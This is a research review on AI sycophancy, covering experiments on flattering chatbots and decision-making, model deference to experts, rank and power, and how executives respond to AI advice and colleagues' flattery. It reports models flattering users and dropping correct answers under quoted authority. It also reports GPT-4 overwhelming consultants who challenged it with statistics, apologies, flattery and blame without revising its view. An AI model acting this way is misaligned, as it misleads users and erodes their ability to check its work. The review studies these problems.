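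For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk for about three minutes to an ordinary AI, or talk to the same AI with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. About half of the conversations used GPT-4o, and the rest used GPT-5.2.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It flattered participants more than it criticised them in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. When participants decided alone, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much choices vary from person to person). After they talked with the ordinary AI, the gap was 0.81, about a fifth smaller.

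More sycophancy removed nearly all of this effect. With the added instruction, 77% of the AI's considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap was 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from the gap with no advice. So sycophancy does affect people, but something else outweighed it in the ordinary AI.

The ordinary AI probably moved people back from the option they favoured by giving them information. People who lean towards an option are likely to have overlooked some of the reasons against it, so hearing even a few of them can change their view. In tasks with a correct answer, participants who talked to the ordinary AI made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. The AI's choice of arguments also seems to have mattered more than its tone. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted how far the AI moved people back better than its agreeableness did,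 and flattery was the weakest predictor.

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82% expected a sycophantic AI to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Only six correctly predicted both that the AI would pull people back and that its sycophancy would counteract this effect.

Looking beyond the average, there was also little sign of harm in particular kinds of task. The AI appeared to bring people closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was clear in only ten. It seemed to drive them apart in only one, which was about how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Neither moral nor complex decisions differed significantly from the rest.

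The overall reduction of about 0.21 standard deviations may overstate the effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so people who had already picked one could only keep it or switch, and any random change of mind looked like correction. When the researchers replaced those choices with participants' certainty about the right option, the overall reduction fell to about 0.13 standard deviations. In tasks without a correct answer, such as deciding how generous to be, moving away from a first leaning isn't obviously an improvement.

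Talking to the ordinary AI made people more confident that they had chosen well. The more sycophantic AI raised their confidence further, although it seems to have reduced their errors by less. People who judged the two by how confident they felt afterwards would therefore prefer the one that apparently helped them less.

### How both results can hold

Cheng and colleagues compared validation with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared slightly one-sided advice with no advice. Suppose executives rate their confidence in a plan from 0 to 100 after consulting one of these advisers. The invented numbers below show two possible outcomes.

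| Adviser | Confidence if validating AI corrects people | Confidence if validating AI entrenches people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Validating AI | 55 | 75 |
| Critical AI | 35 | 55 |

In both columns, executives with the validating AI end up 20 points more confident than those with the critical AI, so we could not use an experiment without the top row to distinguish the columns. Conlon and Schwardmann's result suggests that the middle column is closer to the truth for the decisions they studied, but the last column could still describe personal conflicts better.

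There are two reasons to expect personal conflicts to be different. First, most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had never seen the tasks before and had formed their leanings a minute earlier, so they could change their minds without embarrassment. Admitting fault in a quarrel is much harder. Second, even the more sycophantic AI in the economic tasks devoted nearly a quarter of its considerations to the other side, whereas the validating AI in the live quarrels rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. If people reconsider because they are shown a few reasons they had overlooked, the validating AI gave them very few.

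Political opinions are an intermediate case, since people care about them but can usually change them without apologising to anyone. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues. In that work, standard models had no effect on attitudes, but versions made deliberately sycophantic or critical sometimes did. This hints that standard models may not entrench people's views much, even on subjects they feel strongly about. Conlon and Schwardmann are more cautious, and think sycophancy could do more harm in politics and personal conflict than it did in their tasks.

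The studies also seem to disagree about whether people want sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the validating AI, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic AI as very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But the studies again made different comparisons. People may prefer some validation to condemnation yet gain nothing from more of it, in which case developers would have little reason to make models more sycophantic than they already are. That is mildly reassuring, but ratings after three minutes are weak evidence about a tool people use for years. OpenAI's trial users also seemed to like the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days.

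### Taking a plan to an AI

The conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's study opened with a description of the choice and a sentence about which way the participant was leaning, which is roughly how a decision-maker might describe a plan and ask for a view. If an executive leans towards launching a product in June and the AI raises eight considerations, about five would favour June and three would not. If the executive had missed those three, the conversation would probably do some good, despite the flattery.

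An executive who has worked on the launch for a year has probably heard most of the objections from staff already, so the AI has less to add, while its agreement is still pleasant to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann's data offer a slight hint of this. The ordinary AI pulled people back by 0.36 standard deviations when they had made a mistake on the initial questions about the task, and by 0.19 when they had not. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that the benefit comes from information. Frequent AI users were also corrected more than other people, which at least suggests that experience with AI does not make people easier to flatter.

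The executive may also have defended the June date in front of the board, which makes changing it more like admitting fault in a quarrel. A stored profile and an obvious reluctance to hear objections would both make the AI more agreeable. The user's rank might also change the AI's behaviour, but none of these experiments tested that.

How useful the AI is then depends a lot on what it replaces. If the executive would otherwise have considered the plan alone, the best comparison is with Conlon and Schwardmann's participants who had no advice, and even a sycophantic AI looks useful. If the executive would otherwise have asked a finance director who dislikes the plan, the closer comparison is between a validating and a critical AI, and the executive will probably end up too sure of the plan, at least if the finance director is right.

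Sycophancy might encourage people to replace human advisers with AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. People generally preferred to take advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted for the three weeks. It seemed to come mostly from feeling understood by the AI, not from greater certainty. The effect is small, and the comparison was with friends and family rather than colleagues, but an executive could similarly begin to turn to an agreeable AI instead of a difficult colleague.

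Describing the June and September dates without revealing a favourite could help, because it gives the AI much less to agree with. Conlon and Schwardmann had the AI answer standard opening messages, varying which option the user leaned towards. Its first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to include a given argument when the user leaned towards the option that argument supported. Hiding a preference is harder with an assistant that has read the executive's mail, since the mail may already reveal it. The executive could instead ask for the best case for September, or have a colleague ask from a separate account.

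Compliments are the part of sycophancy that best fits the word, but they predicted choices least well in Conlon and Schwardmann's data, so an executive who has learned to ignore them may still be swayed by the rest. A polite, sober reply with five arguments for June and none for September would be more dangerous than a gushing one that included the three objections.

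## Whether models defer more to users with power or expertise

Language models are more likely to accept a wrong answer when the prompt attributes it to a qualified outsider or a trusted source. A user's own claim to be an expert has little effect, at least on factual questions. There is less evidence about power. Models playing subordinates give in slightly more often than models playing bosses, but when helping people gain power, models seem, if anything, a little warier of users who already have it. No published experiment seems to have compared what a leading model tells a chief executive with what it tells an intern.

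### Expertise, rank and wealth

Expertise, authority, and wealth or fame are different kinds of status, so the results of an experiment on one don't necessarily apply to the others. A heart surgeon may have no say over the hospital's budget, the hospital's chief executive may know little medicine, and a rich or famous donor may have neither expertise nor authority.

Some deference to expertise is sensible. If a model's diagnosis has only a 60% chance of being right and a cardiologist disagrees, the model should probably move towards the cardiologist's view. In most experiments on expertise, the expert is wrong every time, so a model that defers to experts appears too deferential even if deferring would usually make it more accurate. Deference to rank is harder to justify. A chief executive's title is a good reason to believe what they say about the company's plans, but not what they say about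 whether its product is safe.

It also matters whether the person with status is the user or someone the user quotes. A chief executive who asks an assistant about a launch is the user, but if an employee pastes the executive's memo into the assistant, the executive is a quoted authority.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that flattery between people almost always happens within a clear hierarchy, whereas people talk to AI in "role-fluid, status-undefined exchanges". The quoted description fits an anonymous visitor to a public chatbot much better than an executive with a workplace assistant.

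### Bosses and subordinates

The role-play experiment by Vijjini and colleagues varied rank. These are its results for all six models.

| Model | Subordinate persuades boss (%) | Boss persuades subordinate (%) | Boss meets unsafe request (%) | Subordinate meets unsafe request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
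| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

All twelve gaps favour the boss, but most are small. In a comparison of model sizes, the paper reports a statistically significant persuasion gap for the smaller Llama model but not for the larger one. GPT-5's gap of 2.5 percentage points is weak evidence by itself. In a simple comparison, a gap that size would need about 1,700 conversations in each direction to be statistically significant, and the paper describes ten for each of the 11 usable role pairs. The agreement between models is more convincing, although the tests were not fully independent because all the models started from the same set of arguments.

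Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models are less swayed by rank, but the paper's figures make this uncertain. The larger Llama model's persuasion gap is 1.6 points in the main results but above 5 points at every stage of the conversation when the results are broken down by stage. Some of the unsafe requests were also fairly harmless, such as one for a dirty joke, so a two-point rise doesn't mean the models gave dangerous help that much more often.

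Preference training does not seem to be why models respond differently to rank. In two models, versions with and without this training did not differ significantly in how they responded to rank. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini suggests that the models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". If so, adjusting preference training to reduce flattery might not change this behaviour.

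The researchers also asked the models to show no authority bias. GPT-5 then gave way in fewer than 2% of conversations, whichever character was trying to persuade it. This nearly closed the gap, but only by making GPT-5 almost impossible to persuade, which a leader with a good argument would not want in an adviser.

These results are hard to apply to executives, mainly because the models were playing roles. A model playing a teacher who talks to the principal should sound like a teacher, and some deference is part of the role. An ordinary assistant has no such role, though a company could easily give it one by describing it as the chief executive's chief of staff.

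In a smaller experiment, titles also affected how much one model deferred to another. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of the small model GPT-4.1 nano rate the sentiment of film reviews, see each other's ratings and revise their own. One copy was labelled a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", so the labels mixed expertise with rank. The junior moved towards the senior's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior moved towards the junior's in 24%.

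The pattern changed when Barkett paired GPT-4.1 nano with an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. When GPT-4.1 nano had the senior title, it gave way in 37% of trials and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way in 78%. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had the senior title, both gave way about 75% of the time, so the title did not help the weaker model hold firm. GPT-3.5 Turbo may just change its answers easily, but the result is a reason not to assume that all models respond to titles in the same way.

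### Experts whom the user quotes

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, by Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, varied the expertise of a third party. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions like those used to license doctors to three models, each with under 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). After the options, they added a hint that a certain person thought a particular answer was correct. The person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician, and all four suggested the same wrong answer.

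The models did worse as the adviser's standing rose. With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma, while the first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The paper gives the accuracy without a hint as roughly 60%, but also describes the questions as ones the models got right without a hint. The size of the fall is therefore unclear, though accuracy clearly fell further when the adviser had higher standing. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reported a similar hierarchy in medical, scientific and legal questions.

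Joswin and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which revises a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before. Researchers can convert the activations at any layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Gemma, the hint made no measurable difference in the early layers. At layer 28, the probability of the physician's wrong answer rose sharply and that of the correct answer fell sharply. The switch came at layer 17 in Llama and layer 29 in Qwen. When lower-ranking advisers gave Gemma the same hint, the wrong answer did not become more probable than the correct one.

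Next, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the correct answer from the activations when there was no hint. In Gemma, the probes were right more than 90% of the time. On the questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, they were right only about 5% of the time after the change. Random guessing among four options would have been right 25% of the time, so the probes were evidently detecting the physician's answer in place of the correct one.

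Joswin and colleagues conclude that authority erases the model's knowledge, which seems too strong. They trained the probes only on activations from prompts without a hint, so the probes could have missed a correct answer that the model still encoded in a different form. One of the paper's examples suggests that some knowledge survives. Gemma correctly reasoned that a diabetic man who had missed his insulin would have low bicarbonate, but then chose the physician's option, in which bicarbonate was high.

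In a third test, the researchers measured how the physician's hint changed the models' activations on each question, then added that change to the activations when the models answered the same question without the hint. This switched 63% to 82% of the answers to the wrong option. Adding the average change across all questions switched no more than 7%, about as few as adding a random change. On this evidence, the models have no single internal setting for trusting authority that a developer could turn down.

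### Users who call themselves experts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, varied the expertise that users claimed. They tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before each question, the user stated a wrong answer, either with no introduction or while claiming to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced user, such as a professor of computer science.

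When users gave a wrong answer as their opinion without claiming expertise, the models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, and between 46.6% and 95.1% depending on the model. Claimed expertise changed that rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Some of the agreement would have happened anyway, since a weak model that guesses will often pick the user's answer, but this affects all levels of claimed expertise equally. The small effect of claimed expertise fits what Seo and colleagues found.

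Wang and colleagues also examined the internal activations of two of the models. These largely overlapped for beginners, intermediates and experts, which suggests that the models barely distinguished between them. Stating an opinion did change the activations, and in Llama the wrong answer began to overtake the correct one at about layer 19. "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe" in every model.

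### Two results from the same model

Both studies tested the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It responded strongly to a physician's standing in one and hardly at all to a professor's in the other, so the difference must come from the questions or the prompts.

Joswin and colleagues suggest that the order of the prompt may explain the different results. Wang's team put the opinion before the question, while Joswin's team put the hint after the question and the options, when the model would already have begun to form an answer. But the speaker also differed, since Wang's professor was the user and Joswin's physician was someone else.

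Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) helps separate these explanations. They gave eight models trivia questions with a wrong answer attached. In one version, the answer came from a "verified source", and in the other it came from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was pretty sure of it. They then measured how much each version raised the share of wrong answers compared with giving no suggestion. These are the results for five of the models.

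| Model | Rise with a verified source (pp) | Rise with an expert user (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok and GPT-5.4 almost completely ignored the expert user but often accepted the same wrong answer from the source. Gemini resisted both. The other three models, all open-weight, responded to the user at least about three quarters as strongly as to the source.

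Kumar and Chopra also changed the activations inside three open models. They calculated the typical change in activations when a source endorsed an answer, and the typical change when a user did, then removed one or the other. In Qwen, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. In another test, shifting the activations from the source pattern towards the user pattern, without changing the prompt, closed more than half of the gap between the two. This worked whether the endorsement came before the question or after the options.

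The speaker makes a difference in either position, so the order of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Joswin are probably both right about what they tested. Small models agree with a user's opinion whether or not the user claims expertise, and they also follow an outsider with good credentials. Being an outsider isn't enough, since "They believe" had a weaker effect and the models mostly ignored the first-year student.

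Kumar and Chopra did not vary the user's level of expertise, so their study doesn't show whether models would defer more to a professor than to a beginner. Deference to a verified source may also differ from deference to an expert user, because the source isn't a person and the word "verified" suggests that somebody has checked the answer. Kumar and Chopra's average patterns worked well in most of the open models, whereas Joswin's team found that an average pattern did almost nothing. The teams used different models and kinds of question, and either might explain the difference.

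The most practical implication for an executive is that a model might accept a mistaken sales figure from a consultant's report that labels it verified, even if it would resist the same figure when the executive typed it. The report may even have taken the figure from the executive. Training a model to stop agreeing with its users won't necessarily fix this, because agreeing with users and accepting claims from documents are at least partly separate behaviours inside the models.

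### When the model is unsure

Leaders often ask questions that, unlike trivia or exam questions, nobody can answer with certainty. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, studied how uncertainty affects how likely a model is to change its answer. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times and counted a model as certain on that question if it always gave the same answer. They then suggested a new, wrong option and recorded how often the model switched.

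When the suggestion was neutral, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 5.5% of the economics questions where it had been certain and on 21.9% of those where it had not. On business questions, the rates were 13.9% and 29.9%. Some of the changes that look like sycophancy may therefore reflect uncertainty about the answer.

Guo and colleagues also varied who endorsed the new option: no one, the user ("I believe"), or an attending physician or panel of senior economists who had just reviewed the question. The researchers describe this as varying the user's expertise, but the experts are third parties, as in Joswin's study. The experts' review of the question is also a reason to listen to them, apart from their expertise.

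On the economics questions, the expert panel's effect varied by model. It made Mistral and Qwen switch answers more often, even when they had been certain. With GPT-5.4, it only changed how steeply switching rose with uncertainty, and with Olmo it did both. If GPT-5.4 is typical of commercial models, a quoted expert's standing may matter little on settled facts and more on open questions, which are the ones chief executives have to decide.

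### Users with wealth or power

Two studies found that models were stricter with wealthy or powerful people. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models to write jokes in which one kind of person mocks another, then swapped the roles. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to write a wealthy person's joke about a poor person 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. The difference was 58.8 points for GPT-4o but only 3.8 for Grok 4, small enough that it could be due to chance. On average, four of the models also refused 47% of lawyers' jokes about janitors, compared with 20% of janitors' jokes about lawyers.

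When the researchers gave the models finished jokes to interpret, the models also interpreted a joke as more malicious if a wealthy person told it to a poor one. This is the opposite of deference, but it is weak evidence about how models give advice. Swapping the two people changed the target as well as the speaker, so the models may mainly have been protecting the poor person. The wealthy speaker was also a character in the request and not necessarily the user, so a model that refuses a wealthy person's joke about the poor might still praise a wealthy user's business plan.

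*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the decisions that leaders make. It tested 24 models on 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's, in settings such as government, markets and the workplace. In each request, the user was a newcomer, an established figure or already dominant.

Models refused slightly more often as the user's standing rose, with each step up multiplying the odds of refusal by about 1.36. A model that refused 10% of newcomers, for example, would refuse about 17% of dominant users. The effect appeared only when Martorell and colleagues combined all the kinds of power request, and even then it was only moderately clear (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 3% of the time). The result is stronger evidence that models don't defer heavily to powerful users than that they tend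 to refuse them more.

The user's goal mattered much more. Models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the loser was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. Even then, the models usually gave some help. However, the requests didn't specify any means, and many legitimate plans would fit them. These figures are relevant to leaders who might use AI to seize power, but they are weak evidence about flattery, because a model can help with a plan and still be frank about its faults.

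### Candour towards a professor, a student and a chief executive

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models are less frank with important users. Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, false statements in five languages. In some prompts, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement. In others, a professor of the subject asked for academic papers about it. The researchers labelled each phrase in the replies that refuted the statement, questioned it indirectly, confirmed it or praised it.

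The models objected in some way in 65.3% of these replies. When they objected, they tended to contradict students outright more often than professors. Many replies mixed objections with approval, usually with the approval first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies, compared with 29.4% for the models as a group. In a separate study with 300 people, the researchers found that mixed replies may fail to correct a false belief. An executive who reads only the opening lines could miss the objection.

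The professor's standing may not have caused the difference. Professors and students asked for different things, and a request for academic papers may lead to a different style of reply. Some of the professors also attributed the statement to their own research, while some of the students attributed it to a teacher or a textbook. The models objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend, so the source affected the replies.

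To test whether models defer more to leaders, researchers would have to keep the request identical. They could give an assistant the same launch plan, with a serious safety flaw, and the same emails and calendar each time. They would change only the organisation chart, which would list the user as chief executive, a department head or an intern. A second set of prompts could vary whether the user had an engineering background, to separate rank from expertise. The emails and calendar need to stay the same because *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that information from past conversations and stored profiles often increased sycophancy, while users' demographic traits made no significant difference.

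Such a test would also need to score candour and praise separately, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) both treat agreeing with users and praising them as different behaviours. In the launch example, a model might mention the flaw to 90% of interns and 70% of chief executives while praising both equally. That model would be more dangerous than one that told everyone about the flaw but complimented the chief executive first.

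In tests with heads of government, a model might respond to what it has learned about a real president, including the president's opinions, rather than to the office. Researchers could avoid this by inventing a president of a fictional country, though this would make the situation less believable.

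## How executives and experienced professionals respond to AI advice and to flattery

There is little sign so far that leaders are harder to persuade or flatter because they have years of practice with advisers who want something from them. In one experiment, executives who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts than before. In a large survey, chief executives whose colleagues flattered them more were more overconfident and slower to change a failing strategy. But neither study compared leaders with other people, so leaders could still be more resistant than the public, even if they are not immune.

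### Forecasting with ChatGPT or with peers

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested about 300 managers and executives. They showed them a recent share-price chart for Nvidia, a chipmaker whose shares had soared because its products power AI. Participants privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own, without talking to each other. Everyone then made a second forecast.

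*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) compares two groups of executives who began with similar expectations. Those who consulted ChatGPT then raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. After a month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts were found to be less accurate than its first, while the peer group's were more accurate.

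The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because everyone forecast the price of the same share. Suppose both groups started at $140 (an invented figure) and the price a month later was $130. The ChatGPT group's new average of $145.11 would be less accurate than its starting forecast, and the peer group's $137.80 would be more accurate. If the price had instead risen to $150, the same changes would have made the ChatGPT group more accurate and the peer group less accurate. The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of consultation moved executives' forecasts in different directions, but it provides very little evidence about whether ChatGPT usually makes their forecasts less accurate.

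The experiment had no group that reconsidered alone, so some of the $5.11 change could have come just from thinking again. The $7.31 difference between the groups' changes is more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random, but it combines any effect of ChatGPT with any effect of the peers.

The researchers treated a forecast with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, since nobody can predict a share price to the cent. People became more likely to give decimals after consulting ChatGPT and less likely after talking to peers. This measure is indirect, because an executive who copied a figure from ChatGPT would not necessarily feel more confident, and a group that compromised might settle on a round number.

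Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have extrapolated from the past rise, and it lacked the unease people feel when a price has climbed very high. Many executives were also impressed by its detailed, confident answers. In the groups, people heard different views and did not want to look naive, which made extreme forecasts more moderate. The experiment did not separate these explanations, so its implications for newer models are unclear. The version of ChatGPT it used had no live market data, which current chatbots with web access can get. But if executives were responding to detail and confidence, a better model could sway them more.

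The study did not test deliberate persuasion, because ChatGPT had no instructions to raise anyone's forecast. It also did not test how executives respond to AI advice in their own field, since presumably few of them forecast share prices professionally.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

The executives had no particular reason to argue with ChatGPT, but researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied professionals at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) who did argue with GPT-4. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. The smaller figure may count only those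 who tried to check GPT-4's answers.

GPT-4's response to a challenge typically escalated in three stages:

1. It defended its recommendation more intensely, with a flood of statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion.
2. If the consultant pressed further, it became more emotional. It apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more effort and transparency, but did not change its conclusion.
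3. If the questions continued, it used a wider mix of tactics. It made claims about its own credibility, reinforced its logic and tried to build rapport, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch.

Some of GPT-4's replies to consultants looked like concessions, such as "You are correct in your assessment" or an apology that treated the error as minor. One reply apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing financial data.

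This seems to contradict the tests in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", but the results may differ because people asked for different things. Those tests use questions with a known answer, so a doubtful user implies that the model got it wrong. Consultants who asked GPT-4 to justify its choice of brand were asking for more arguments for that brand, and GPT-4 supplied them. The education commentator Stephen Downes, who makes a similar objection, doubts that the case had a correct answer and points out that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor.

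It is also unclear how well the tactics worked. Walsh reports what GPT-4 wrote, but not how many consultants changed their recommendation because of it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the research, says only that the tactics "could overwhelm" users and lead them to override their own judgement. One of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, concludes that the whole approach of having people check an AI's work is "compromised". That goes too far if the evidence is a count of tactics, since some consultants may have read GPT-4's arguments and ignored them.

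An experiment that BCG ran with 758 of its consultants, mostly junior, gives better evidence of harm, because some of them worked without AI. On a business problem beyond GPT-4's abilities, many consultants accepted its misleading answer without questioning it, and those who used GPT-4 performed 23% worse than those who did not. But around 90% improved with GPT-4 on creative work, and people did best when they did not edit its output. A consultant who learned to trust GPT-4 on the creative task would therefore have been wrong to trust it on the business problem. The consultants were doing the sort of work they were hired for, though a partner with 20 years' experience might have spotted the error.

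GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of the persuasive techniques that models use in everyday conversation, found important differences between models. It also found that compliments were 16.4 percentage points more common when users shared anecdotes, and evidence-based persuasion was 11.8 points more common when they asked factual questions, but the overall density of persuasion stayed about the same. An executive who asks only factual questions may therefore get fewer compliments but about as much persuasion.

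The BCG study recommends checking facts outside the chat, which seems sensible whichever model is used. Challenging the model inside the chat gives it another chance to argue, and the experiments with debaters suggest that AI persuades largely by supplying more material than anyone can check.

### How colleagues flatter their way up

Long before chatbots, management researchers studied how the people around chief executives flatter them. They call attempts to win someone's favour "ingratiation". It mainly takes the form of praise and "opinion conformity", which means voicing agreement with the other person's views and is close to what AI researchers call sycophancy.

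Flatterers often get what they want. In *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) surveyed managers and chief executives at large US companies in the Forbes 500. Managers who ingratiated themselves more with their chief executive, including by doing favours, were more likely to get board seats at other companies where that chief executive was a director. Ingratiation partly made up for the lack of an elite education or social background.

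Westphal and Stern also describe a meta-analysis of 69 studies of ingratiation (Gordon, 1996). It found positive effects on how much people liked the flatterer, and weaker but still significant effects on how competent they thought the flatterer was. If AI flattery works the same way, it might make an executive enjoy using an assistant more than trust its analysis.

Some of the reasons flattery works between people may not apply to AI. People feel they owe something in return for a compliment, and a chief executive can recommend a manager who flatters them. It is less clear that people feel indebted to software. Westphal and Stern also quote the idea that people enjoy even flattery they see through, because it shows they are important enough to court. Praise from a chatbot that praises everybody doesn't show this. But neither reason is needed for people to enjoy being told they are right,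 or to risk believing it.

INSEAD Knowledge describes research by Keeves, Westphal and McDonald in which managers who flattered their chief executive quickly came to resent that executive. It suggests this might help explain why managers around Al Dunlap, a chief executive whom investors sued for fraud, were so quick to help investigators. A resentful manager may eventually stop flattering the boss or turn on them, while an AI assistant may have no such resentment and can go on praising the same executive for years.

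### What flattery does to chief executives

The most relevant study of how flattery affects its target is *Set up for a Fall*, by Park, Westphal and Stern (2011). In January 2001, they sent surveys to the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales of more than $100 million, and 42% replied. They also surveyed the directors and senior managers these chief executives dealt with, many of them at other companies. The analysis covers 451 chief executives and uses replies from 3,135 colleagues.

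Colleagues reported giving the chief executive a slightly exaggerated compliment about a strategic issue an average of 3.64 times in the past year, and expressing agreement they did not fully feel an average of 3.31 times. The researchers had contacted about 13 colleagues for each chief executive who replied, so a typical chief executive might have received an exaggerated compliment roughly once a week. Someone who consults a flattering AI every day could easily receive more exaggerated compliments than that.

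Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking chief executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership against those of their peers, then subtracting the average rating that each executive's own colleagues gave in the survey. They measured strategic change by using company accounts to see how much spending on things like advertising, research and equipment shifted over the next two years, and whether the company entered or left product markets.

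The table shows how some characteristics of the chief executives correlated with both measures. With 451 people, a correlation between about −0.09 and 0.09 could easily be due to chance.

| Characteristic | Correlation with overconfidence | Correlation with strategic change |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and agreement received | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Social status among corporate leaders | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| Positive press coverage | 0.22 | −0.16 |
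| Years as a top executive | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Age | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Years in the current job | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| Advice sought from people who were not friends | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Advice sought from people with different backgrounds | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Independence of the board | −0.04 | 0.09 |

Chief executives who received more flattery were more overconfident and changed their strategy less. The correlations were modest, with flattery accounting for about 6% of the variation in overconfidence. In a further analysis, overconfident chief executives were especially unlikely to change strategy when their company was doing badly, which is when change would probably help most.

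Chief executives who had spent longer as top executives were no less overconfident than the others, and neither were older ones. Long experience therefore probably doesn't teach leaders to see themselves accurately, though this comparison didn't test whether the same amount of flattery affects veterans less than newcomers.

Status may make matters worse by attracting flattery. Chief executives with prestigious directorships, degrees and club memberships received more of it (a correlation of 0.31), particularly from lower-status colleagues. They have more favours to give, so more people have a reason to flatter them.

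Park and colleagues also found that companies that kept their strategy tended to go on doing badly, and that their boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive. At companies performing well below average, the researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the chance of dismissal by 64%, which would take a 10% chance to about 16%. The 64% figure depends on a chain of estimates, from flattery to overconfidence to strategy to performance to dismissal, so it is much less certain than the first link in that chain.

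### Whether the flattery was the cause

A survey alone can show that flattered chief executives are more overconfident, but not that flattery is the cause. Overconfident people may invite flattery or surround themselves with flatterers. Colleagues might also flatter weak chief executives more, and those executives might stick with bad strategies for reasons unrelated to flattery.

Park and colleagues checked these possibilities. The chief executives' colleagues privately rated the judgement of heavily flattered chief executives about as highly as that of other chief executives, so flattery was not just a sign of weakness. The results also held when they adjusted for narcissism, how often chief executives sought out lower-status colleagues and, for 313 of the chief executives, overconfidence a year earlier. They measured strategic change after the flattery, which makes it harder to argue that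 the change, or lack of it, came first.

Statistical adjustments can account only for factors that researchers measure. For example, a chief executive who has publicly staked their reputation on a strategy might attract agreement from colleagues and also refuse to abandon the strategy, even if the agreement had no effect on that decision.

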